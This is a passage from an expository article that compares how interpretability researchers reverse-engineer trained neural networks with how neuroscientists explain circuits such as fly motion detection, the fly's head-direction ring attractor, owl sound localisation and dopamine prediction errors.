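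Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the signals entering the neurons. These are different stages of the computation, so both sets of measurements can be right. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same algorithm. Complete access to the weights does not settle that, because the answer depends on which differences matter for the purpose.

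The case also shows that a model can fit data well and still describe the wrong method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a formula for the Clock accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in artificial data generated by the Pizza. The figure follows from the Pizza's extra factor, the absolute value of a cosine. Over a full turn, this factor averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so a formula that omits it still explains (2/π)² ÷ ½, or 81 per cent, of the variation. A neuroscientist would have good reason to be pleased with a model that fitted real recordings this well.

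### Can comparison scores find the right architecture?

Guest and colleagues object on principle to judging a brain model by how well its activity matches neural recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested the practice in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew.

The team used six image-recognition networks. Three were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others included a recurrent network, whose signals loop back, and a transformer. Each network in turn was the target, standing in for the brain, and the team tested which of the six matched it best. The correct match was the network with the same architecture as the target, usually trained from a different random start. The team recorded 3,000 units per layer, without noise, while the networks processed 3,200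 images of objects.

One common score uses regression to find the weighted sum of the candidate's units that best predicts each target unit, then measures the correlation between prediction and response. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one had a higher median score for several layers in three of the networks. The recurrent network was sometimes the best match for the activity of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have taken it as evidence for feedback loops.

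Regression can miss a difference in how the target and candidate are built. Suppose the target has units *x* and *y*, while the candidate has units that compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Half the sum of the candidate's units is *x*, and half their difference is *y*, so the candidate gets a perfect score even though none of its units behaves like any of the target's.

Another common score, centred kernel alignment, compares which images the two networks represent as similar. The correct architecture scored highest for every target, though sometimes by a small margin. Han and colleagues then made the test more like the questions neuroscientists ask. They removed the target's exact architecture from the candidates and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. The scores of the 12 convolutional candidates and the 14 transformers overlapped in almost all layers.

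These conditions were much better than any laboratory's. Han and colleagues estimate that typical brain recordings correspond to between 1 and 200 units per layer, and nobody can be sure that the right model is among the candidates. Recording more units and using more natural images improved the results. The team also suggests designing images to which particular architectures should respond differently. For instance, a network with only local connections should show no early interaction between distant parts of a picture. Marr used the same strategy on his two algorithms for depth perception.

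### Networks with a known program

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could dispute which algorithm the networks used for modular addition because nobody had written it. Other researchers avoid this problem by starting with a program and turning it into a network. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. The compiled network marks each *x* with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and its attention averages these numbers. After "axbx", the result is 2 ÷ 4, or one half.

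Researchers can test an analysis method on such a network by comparing its result with the program. Later in 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues did this with an automatic method that tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that matter. It recovered the circuits of two small compiled programs. A method that succeeds on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones, because a compiler gives each part one distinct job and training usually does not. In *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow a known circuit, which makes the weights more realistic while the correct answer is still known.

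In 2025, *MIB*, a larger comparison by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, tested methods on four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models without a compiled answer. The best methods for finding circuits estimated the effect of every connection or trained a filter to select the important ones. The best method for finding where a model stores a particular quantity required researchers to specify that quantity. Hardware analysts also have the advantage of knowing their target when they search a netlist for an adder.

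### How hard is the search, and is there only one answer?

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. A layer of 512 neurons, like the worm's 302, has far too many subsets to test them all. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that for many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest sufficient circuit, no method can be fast on every network if P and NP differ, as computer scientists widely assume. Many of these problems stay hard even when researchers accept approximate answers.

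A less demanding goal can be easy to reach. Suppose a researcher lists the 512 neurons and switches off all those above a chosen point in the list. The behaviour works with none off and fails with all off, so the researcher can test the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from working to failing, and so on. Nine tests are enough to find a working circuit that fails when one particular neuron is also removed. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. It may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, so it falls well short of explaining the behaviour.

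The hardness results concern worst-case networks. Training may produce networks that are much easier to analyze, as it did in the one Nanda and colleagues studied, where the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency. But an analyst who relies on this has to show that the network in question is one of the easy ones.

A search may also find too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined networks that compute logical functions and are small enough to list every possible circuit and interpretation. By the field's usual standards for accepting an explanation, many different circuits reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and a single circuit usually had many valid interpretations. Starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network did not help, because several incompatible algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm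 could fit in more than one place.

An invented network shows how this happens and when an experiment can help. Its output should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Hidden unit P turns on if at least one input is on, and Q turns on if both are. The output turns on when P is on and Q is off.

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
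| both on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One analyst might say that the network computes "at least one, but not both". Another might say that P + Q counts the active inputs and that the output detects a count of one. Both accounts fit every row. If an experimenter turns both inputs on and forces P off, the count becomes 1, so the second account predicts an active output, but the output stays off. This rules out the second account. However, P = 0 with Q = 1 never occurs naturally, so an experimenter who imposed only natural patterns could not tell the two accounts apart. A third analyst might read P being off as a signal that neither input is on. This account differs from the first only in the choice of code, and no experiment can distinguish them.

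Méloux and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. For many purposes, it only needs to predict the effects of interventions. Their results come from tiny networks and depend on the criteria for accepting an explanation, and fewer explanations would meet stricter criteria. Even so, the results give researchers who find one working circuit a strong reason to keep looking for others.

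### Does a single unit mean anything?

For years, researchers doubted that the neurons in a trained network have definite functions, as the gates in a netlist do. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns. Many researchers began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the neurons' activity into cleaner "features".

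Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of these learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped describe the original evidence for superposition, argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. Responses that look unrelated often come from one concept that has expanded by association. One neuron first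 detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how much weak activity is counted and what is considered a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea in more measurable ways in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they examined in another Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the task was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. When a model simulated a silenced neuron's strong activity from its description, this repaired 73 per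 cent of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap's Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines how neurons affect the rest of the model instead of what makes them fire. In one model, the same neuron is active in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the Gospel author John. The topics are unrelated, but in both passages the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

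Even so, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which suggests that most facts don't have their own neuron, although the neurons they changed generally represented related concepts. Information may also still be compressed in the shared channel that carries signals between layers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors expects compression there but not in the neurons themselves.

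Size is a further problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear meaning, a list of the meanings does not explain how the neurons produce the next word, just as knowing that every transistor in the 6502 is a simple switch did not explain the chip.

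### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, proposed a way around these difficulties. A programmer can specify a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that such a network is far easier to understand through its architecture, objective and learning rule than through its trained connections. By analogy, the rules by which brains develop and learn may be much simpler than the adult brain, so neuroscientists should concentrate on those rules.

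The proposal is attractive because it replaces an enormous description with a short one, much as Kerstjens and Zador's growth program would replace a wiring diagram. The short description also explains things that the weights cannot, such as why the network has a particular ability. A researcher can change one line of the code, retrain the network and see what difference it makes.

However, the recipe leaves out the learned algorithm. Someone who knew everything about the task and the training rule in modular addition would still not know that the network places numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues changed only how much the attention could vary, and some of the resulting networks passed their test for the Pizza algorithm while others failed. Anyone with the recipe can run it, but that produces another set of weights, which would still have to be analyzed as Nanda and colleagues analyzed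 theirs.

Their study suggests that researchers may need to understand a trained network before they can understand how it learned. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds of training, accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low, so nothing seemed to be happening. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how well the network would do with only those frequencies, or without them. These measurements showed that the circular method was forming steadily during this period. Accuracy improved suddenly later, when the training rule removed the memorized answers.

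*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) combines the two approaches, explaining both how two-layer networks learn modular addition and how the trained networks compute it. To be complete, Lillicrap and Kording's proposal would need a theory like this one, which predicts the algorithm from the training recipe. But this theory covers a task as simple as adding hours on a clock, and it came after several years of work on the finished networks.

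### Which lessons carry over to a brain?

The failures carry over to brains more easily than the successes. If a comparison score fails to distinguish two architectures when the data are noiseless and the correct architecture is among the candidates, it will not usually do better when the data are noisy and the correct one is missing. Many explanations fitted Méloux and colleagues' networks, and with less access to a brain, researchers could rule out fewer of them. The hardness proofs carry over less directly because they apply to artificial networks of a certain mathematical form. A brain could be easier or harder to reverse engineer than the worst of those networks.

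Nanda and colleagues' success depended on access that no neuroscientist has. They could check all 12,769 inputs, replace hundreds of neurons with formulas at once, and then restore the original network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to see which features recurred. The nearest equivalent in biology is a large group of genetically identical worms, which still differ in experience and through chance events in their development.

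Some of the methods could transfer to neuroscience in a weaker form. Hewitt, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single pattern of activity that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly the experimenter applied it. A neuroscientist who stimulates a group of cells at only one strength could therefore reach a conclusion that is true at that strength and wrongly extend it to others. Testing several strengths is easier than building a new instrument.

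The "John" neuron suggests another change. Its role looked incoherent when judged by evidence like a tuning curve. To learn what a neuron contributes, an experimenter also has to perturb it and measure the effect on the cells that receive its signals, preferably in several situations. Randi and colleagues' atlas provides such measurements for the worm, but only for immobilized animals, so it cannot show how a neuron's effect changes with what the worm is doing.

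## Which engineering ideas have explained real neural circuits?

Neuroscientists can also start from a task the brain performs, as an engineer would. They work out what kind of device could do it, then look for one in the tissue. Brette objects to engineering concepts in general, but experimenters can test a proposal of this kind if it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

### How a fly detects motion

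A single light-sensitive cell cannot signal the direction of motion, because its light changes in the same way whether a bar passes from left to right or from right to left. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a device that could, after studying how a beetle turns in response to moving patterns. It compares the brightness *A* and *B* at two neighbouring points. It delays one signal by a time *τ*, multiplies it by the other, and subtracts the result of doing the same in reverse:

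*R*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − *τ*)*B*(*t*) − *A*(*t*)*B*(*t* − *τ*).

Suppose a spot of light crosses point A at step 1 and point B at step 2, and the delay is one step. At step 2 the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so *R* is 1. If the spot moves the other way, *R* is −1. In the full model, a filter spreads the delay over time, so the device responds to a range of speeds.

The model predicts that its response to moving stripes depends on how many pass each second, not simply on how fast they move. If it responds best at 20 degrees a second when the stripes repeat every 20 degrees, it will respond best at 40 degrees a second when they repeat every 40. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) reports that large motion-sensitive neurons in the fly's brain behave this way. Motion in one direction excites these neurons and motion in the opposite direction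 inhibits them, as the subtraction implies.

The large neurons pool signals from much of the eye, so some smaller cells must compare neighbouring points first. These cells were too small to record from easily, and finding them took more than half a century. Genetic tools then let researchers make chosen cell types glow when active, or silence them. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions. When researchers blocked both types, the large neurons stopped responding to motion and the fly no longer tended to turn with a moving scene.

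The fly's circuit also performs the subtraction, but in a different place from the one in the model. T4 and T5 cells excite the large neurons directly. They also excite another cell type, which inhibits the large neurons that prefer the opposite direction. When researchers silenced this intermediate type, motion opposite to a large neuron's preferred direction no longer inhibited it, while its response to motion in the preferred direction was unchanged. The large neurons in these flies also responded to patterns that moved in several directions at once. The subtraction therefore seems to help the fly distinguish a turn, which moves the whole scene one way, from forward flight, which makes the scene expand.

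Researchers also had to revise the multiplication. Horace Barlow and William Levick had proposed a rival model for the rabbit's retina, in which a delayed signal cancels the response to motion in the wrong direction instead of boosting the response to the right one. Haag and colleagues tested both ideas by lighting neighbouring points of the fly's eye one after the other, and found that T4 and T5 cells use both mechanisms, in different parts of the area they respond to. Each cell has a fast central input with slower inputs on either side. Takemura, Nern and colleagues had already found in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (2017) that T4's wiring was more complex than either model, and later work identified at least seven types of input cell.

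*A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings from T4 and its inputs in living flies to explain how a cell can multiply. One input, Mi9, is active in the dark. It releases glutamate, which opens chloride channels in T4 and makes the cell less responsive to excitation. A bright edge moving in T4's preferred direction silences Mi9 before the excitation arrives, so T4 is unusually responsive when it does.

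A simplified equation shows why this resembles multiplication. If *E* is the strength of the excitation and *I* that of the inhibition, both relative to the cell's normal leak of current, the voltage is roughly

*V* = *E*/(1 + *E* + *I*),

as a fraction of the highest possible value. Let *I* be 2 in the dark. With no excitation, removing the inhibition leaves the voltage at zero. An excitation of 1 raises it to 0.25 if the inhibition stays, and to 0.5 if the inhibition has gone. The two changes together therefore do more than the sum of what each does alone. For motion in the opposite direction, another input inhibits T4 before the excitation arrives. If that raises *I* to 6, the voltage reaches only 0.125. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system likewise relied mainly on the timing of this inhibition.

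Groschner and colleagues found the predicted change in T4's electrical resistance, which determines how much a given current changes the cell's voltage. The resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value just before the response to a bright edge moving in the preferred direction, but did not rise for the other edges and directions they tested. They then blocked the gene for the chloride channel in T4. Normal cells gave 73 per cent of their full response to motion 60 degrees off their preferred direction, and the altered cells gave 90 per cent. Walking flies with the channel blocked in T4 and T5 turned too much in response to bright edges but not dark ones.

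The multiplication therefore seems to matter more for making the cell selective than for boosting the preferred response. This could explain why silencing Mi9 made flies turn slightly more instead of less, a result that Borst and colleagues had counted against the mechanism. The circuit is still not fully understood. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reports that two types of inhibitory feedback neuron, which neither classic model includes, also affect how selective T4 and T5 are.

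### The fly's compass

An animal that navigates needs to keep track of its heading. Its brain must represent only one direction at a time, maintain it when there is nothing to see, and update it as the animal turns. In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain direction-sensitive neurons in rats proposed a network called a ring attractor. Each neuron represents one heading, and the neurons form a ring in order of heading. Neighbours excite one another, while inhibition spreads widely, so a single "bump" of activity survives and suppresses any others. The ring describes only the connections, so the neurons could be anywhere in the brain.

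In the fly, the neurons that track heading are physically arranged in a ring. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported that a bump of activity moves around a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain as the fly turns. The bump's movement alone does not show that these neurons maintain it, since they might be copying activity from elsewhere.

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) therefore used a laser to create artificial bumps of activity in flies whose compass neurons were sensitive to light. As the new bump grew, the old one faded and disappeared. After the team turned off the laser, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. The drift ruled out a simpler circuit in which the most active neuron suppresses all the others, because a bump in such a circuit should sometimes jump to a distant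 place at random.

The team also used the laser to distinguish between two kinds of ring. If each neuron's influence varies smoothly around the whole ring, moving the bump farther should take more laser power. If excitation reaches only near neighbours and inhibition is equally strong everywhere else, the distance should hardly matter. The power needed to make the bump jump did not differ significantly between 90 and 180 degrees, which supported the second kind.

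Something must also move the bump for it to follow the fly's turns in the dark. The shape of neurons called P-ENs led Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, to suspect that these neurons do this. P-ENs receive signals from the compass neurons and send them back to the ring slightly to one side. Those from the left half of the brain shift the signal clockwise, and those from the right half counterclockwise. If a left turn makes the left half more active, the bump will move clockwise, opposite to the turn, much as a compass card seems to rotate when a ship turns.

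Recordings confirmed that P-ENs on each side fire more when the fly turns towards that side. Their firing rates differed by an average of 5.6 spikes a second between fast turns in the two directions. Blocking the P-ENs' output also affected the activity of the compass neurons. The fly evidently uses the bump to steer. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes a later experiment in which researchers briefly stimulated P-ENs and made the bump jump. The fly usually turned soon afterwards in the direction that would correct the apparent error, and in 40 per cent of trials this brought the bump back to where it had been.

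The theory's main difficulty was the size of the circuit. The fly's compass has only about eight distinct units, 45 degrees apart, and theorists had expected such a small ring to have a few favourite headings. A bump anywhere else would slide towards one of these when the fly stopped. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for this in flies walking in the dark and found no sign of it. They then studied a ring of *N* neurons whose inputs *h* follow the equation

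*τ* d*h*ⱼ/d*t* = −*h*ⱼ + (1/*N*) Σₖ [*J*_I + *J*_E cos(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ₖ) + *v* sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ₖ)] *φ*(*h*ₖ) + *c*.

Here *θ* is a neuron's preferred heading, *J*_E sets the strength of local excitation, and *J*_I sets the inhibition. The turning speed *v* moves the bump, *c* is a constant input, and *φ* turns negative values into zero, so only some neurons are active.

When the bump moves a little, activity rises on one side of its centre and falls on the other, in proportion to the sine of each neuron's angle from the centre. The network feeds this change back to itself, multiplied by

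(*J*_E/*N*) Σ sin²*θ*ₖ,

where the sum covers the active neurons and measures their angles from the centre. If the result is below 1, the change fades and the bump slides back. If it is above 1, the change grows and the bump slides further. At exactly 1 the bump stays where it is.

With eight neurons, four active, the angles are −67.5, −22.5, 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. The squares of their sines add up to 2, so *J*_E has to be 4. If it were 3.6, the factor would be 0.9, and the bump would slide back over about ten times the neurons' response time. Noorman and colleagues showed that a ring of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 values of *J*_E that let it hold any heading, one for each possible number of active neurons. But such a small ring is sensitive to noise and to slight errors in the strength of its connections.

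These calculations use an idealized ring with smoothly varying connections. Kim and colleagues' tests counted against such connections, although Noorman and colleagues found similar behaviour with other connection patterns. The real wiring supports the general idea better than the details. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes the shifted loops that P-ENs form with the compass neurons. But *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* (Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier models were too simple to match the connectome. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues built rings from the synapse counts of the compass neurons and inhibitory Δ7 neurons. Three versions reproduced the activity of the compass neurons equally well. They differ in which Δ7 neurons should be active, so recording from those cells could distinguish between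 the versions.

### Delay lines for locating sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If the ears are 20 centimetres apart and the sound comes from 30 degrees to the right, the difference in arrival time is about 0.2 × sin 30° ÷ 343 = 0.00029 seconds. A single spike lasts longer than that, yet people and many other animals use such differences to locate sounds.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how neurons could measure them. Axons from the two ears would run along a row of neurons from opposite ends, so the time a signal took to arrive from each ear would vary along the row. A neuron would fire most when signals from both ears arrived together. For the sound above, this would be the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 0.29 milliseconds longer than its path from the left. The row would thus convert the time difference into the position of the most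 active neuron, which other neurons could use.

The barn owl, which can catch mice in complete darkness, has a circuit much like this. Around 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi recorded from the place in its brainstem where signals from the two ears meet. Axons from the two ears entered from opposite sides, and their spikes arrived later the further they had to travel. The neurons between them responded best when signals from both ears arrived at the same time.

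Many researchers once assumed that mammals had the same arrangement. Mammals do have neurons that detect coincidences, but in 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues found that the delays these cells prefer in guinea pigs do not cover the useful range evenly. Many were longer than any delay a guinea pig's head can produce, which would be wasteful in Jeffress's scheme. The neurons' firing changes most steeply when a sound comes from nearly straight ahead. The brain could therefore locate a sound by comparing the total activity on its left and right sides, without a separate neuron for each position.

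The source of the delays is also disputed. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition in gerbils and found that the neurons' preferred delays changed, although the length of the axons had not. They concluded that precisely timed inhibition helped set the delay. Later recordings from inside these neurons cast doubt on that explanation too and pointed to the cells' own electrical properties.

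Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered a reason for the difference between owls and small mammals. They calculated that the most accurate arrangement of preferred delays for locating sounds depends on head size and the sound's pitch. An even spread works best at the high pitches that owls use, while two separate groups work better for low sounds and small heads. If they are right, Jeffress reasoned correctly about the task, but the best solution differs between owls and gerbils.

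### Dopamine and prediction errors

The idea that dopamine neurons help an animal learn to predict rewards comes from machine learning. In temporal-difference learning, a program estimates the value *V* of each moment, meaning how much reward will follow. It then compares successive estimates:

*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ.

Here *r* is the reward received, *γ* discounts later rewards, and *δ* is the prediction error. The program corrects its earlier estimate by adding *αδ*, where *α* is the learning rate.

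Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, with *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.1. On the first trial nothing predicts the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 and the tone's value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.1 at the tone, which arrives unexpectedly, and 0.9 at the juice. After many trials the error is 1 at the tone and 0 at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1 at the moment it was due.

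Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in the same way. At first the neurons fired a burst when the monkey received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue meant juice was coming, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the experimenters withheld the juice, the neurons fell briefly silent at the time it should have come. This pause is especially good evidence because the only event at that moment is the failure of an expectation. A theory that dopamine signals pleasure would not predict the shift from the juice to the cue.

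Stimulation experiments later suggested that the signal also causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, since there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons when such a reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the new cue.

Some recent results are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes.

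| | About 1 minute apart | About 10 minutes apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials in an hour | 50 | 6 |
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before the mice licked at the tone | 94 | 8.8 |

Both groups started licking at the tone after about an hour and a half of training, so giving the first group ten times as many trials did not help it learn sooner. A second comparison, with waits of 30 and 300 seconds, gave a similar tenfold difference in the number of trials. Mice that learned to expect a shock showed the same pattern, with a threefold difference.

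A modeller can fit these results by making *α* ten times larger for the mice that waited longer, but temporal-difference learning doesn't explain why it should be larger. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal looks back for cues that came before each reward. This model predicts that the animal learns more from each reward when rewards are further apart.

Prediction-error models also have difficulty explaining the effect of the time between trials. Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as a reward approaches, and *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that this depends on how long the animal waits between trials. The models can produce such ramps with a suitable *γ*, but it is unclear why *γ* should change with the wait.

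Qian and colleagues challenged the backward-looking model by giving animals extra rewards, which weakens the link between a cue and its reward. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the link more than those that followed another cue. The researchers took this as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as partly the same, which would have protected the link. This is possible, but the explanation makes the backward-looking model more flexible and therefore harder to test.

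The evidence that the firing of dopamine neurons often tracks the prediction error *δ* is much stronger than the evidence for the rest of the theory. An engineer building a mouse's reward system would need the full learning rule, which the first recordings could not identify.

### Designing within limits

In *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin ask why neurons have the sizes, speeds and firing rates they do, and look for answers in engineering limits on energy, space and noise. Energy is a serious limit. *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network* reports that the brain accounts for about 2 per cent of a mammal's weight but 20 per cent of its energy use.

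Noise makes information expensive. Suppose that a synapse has *n* ion channels, which open partly at random, and that its signal-to-noise ratio (the power of the signal divided by that of the noise) is also *n*. A standard formula from communications engineering gives the most information that one signal can carry:

½ log₂(1 + *n*) bits.

If each channel costs one unit of energy and keeping the synapse running costs another ten, the results are:

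| Channels | Bits per signal | Energy | Bits per 100 units of energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 17 | 8.8 |
| 15 | 2 | 25 | 8.0 |
| 63 | 3 | 73 | 4.1 |
| 255 | 4 | 265 | 1.5 |

A synapse needs 17 times as many channels to carry 4 bits as it does to carry 2. Two synapses with 15 channels each could together carry 4 bits using 50 units of energy instead of 265, as long as they carried different information. This is why Sterling and Laughlin expect brains to send information through many slow lines that each use little energy, instead of a few fast lines that each use a lot. But very small synapses are also inefficient, because their fixed energy use makes up too much of the total.

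The calculation predicts that if a synapse evolved to save energy, its signals should be smaller than the size that carries the most information. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes a test of this prediction at the synapse that passes signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Larger currents would have carried more information, but currents larger or smaller than the natural size carried less information per unit of energy.

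This is good evidence for that synapse, but not every neuron is equally energy-efficient. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* compares "brisk" and "sluggish" cells in the guinea pig's retina. The brisk cells send more information per second, which an animal may need, but each of their spikes carries less information and probably uses more energy. A researcher who can choose between speed, accuracy and energy efficiency after seeing the data will always find something the neuron does well. Sterling and Laughlin's approach is therefore strongest when the researcher measures resource use first and then predicts a number. The approach explains why parts are a certain size or speed, but it doesn't show what a circuit computes.

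### Must a brain have a read-write memory?

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King drew a much bolder conclusion about mechanism from a task that animals perform. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then walks almost straight home. If it has gone 40 metres east and 30 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away. To know this, it must keep a running total of its distance in each direction and update the totals with every step. Gallistel and King held that the brain must therefore have a memory like a computer's, in which it can store a number and read it back for a later calculation.

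Their argument depends on how much simpler such a memory makes the machine. A machine that recorded the ant's position to the nearest metre, up to 100 metres in each direction, would have to distinguish 201 × 201 = 40,401 positions. Building it would be impractical if every position needed its own state and its own rules for moving to the next one. The machine could instead store the position as two eight-bit numbers and update them with an adder. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* presents the general argument that brains need something that stores and recovers symbols, like the tape of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

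Most neuroscientists think that brains store memories by changing the strength of synapses. Gallistel and King objected that a synapse mixes different facts about the past into one value. In the juice example, a value of about 0.5 could mean that the animal had received seven full drops after the tone, or a great many half-drops, and no later calculation could recover the number or size of the drops. *Cellular computation and cognition* summarizes the objection as a claim that animals remember facts, such as distances and amounts, and not just associations between events. Gallistel and King suggested looking for the memory inside cells. *The Immune Syntax Revisited* quotes them as saying it would be "curious" if brains did not use something like the machinery of DNA and RNA, which already stores information very compactly.

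Some researchers who locate memory in synapses accept part of this criticism. *The molecular biology of memory* calls long-lasting changes in synapses a key step in storing memories, but adds that strengthening one synapse cannot store a complex memory; the change has to occur within a group of neurons. A group could store the number and the size of the rewards separately even if one synapse could not. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* defends models of the ant's navigation made of ordinary neurons and synapses, although it says Gallistel is probably right about more sophisticated kinds of thought.

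The fly's compass gives these critics a real example of a kind of read-write memory, made of neurons that excite and inhibit one another. It stores a heading, updates it when the fly turns, and makes it available for steering. The same pattern of connections works all around the ring, so the circuit does not need a separate rule for every heading. A similar circuit might keep track of distance.

But a bump of activity is easily disrupted, and ants can remember the way home for hours. In 2022 Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues cooled ants until they lost consciousness. When the ants recovered, they set off in the right direction but did not walk far enough. So the memory is probably not held in activity alone. The experiment does not show whether the rest is stored in the strength of synapses or in molecules inside the cells.

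If the ant walks straight home from a place it has never been before, with no landmarks to guide it, something in its body must have kept information about its journey. Gallistel and King's premise establishes this, but not what form the information takes. A computer engineer would probably choose a register, but that choice is good evidence about an ant only if the ant has the same parts to work with.

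### When does a job reveal the mechanism?

Engineers can sometimes prove that any device that does a certain job must have a particular feature. Borst and colleagues list three requirements for detecting the direction of motion: inputs from at least two places, different timing in the two inputs, and a nonlinear way of combining them. Here we seem able to infer much of the mechanism from the job alone.

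Whether a motion detector needs inputs with different timing depends on which feature of its output is used to signal direction. In one model from Poleg-Polsky (2026), *Machine learning discovers numerous new computational principles supporting elementary motion detection*, the detector adds two inputs whose responses have the same timing and differ only in connection strength. Suppose that each input's signal jumps to its full size and then halves at every step, and that the full sizes are 1 and 2. If the weak input comes first and the strong one follows a step later, the sum peaks at 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. In the other order, it peaks at 2. The total over time is 6 in both cases, so a detector that responds to the total cannot tell the directions apart. A neuron that fires only when its voltage exceeds 2.2 can, but that threshold is itself nonlinear.

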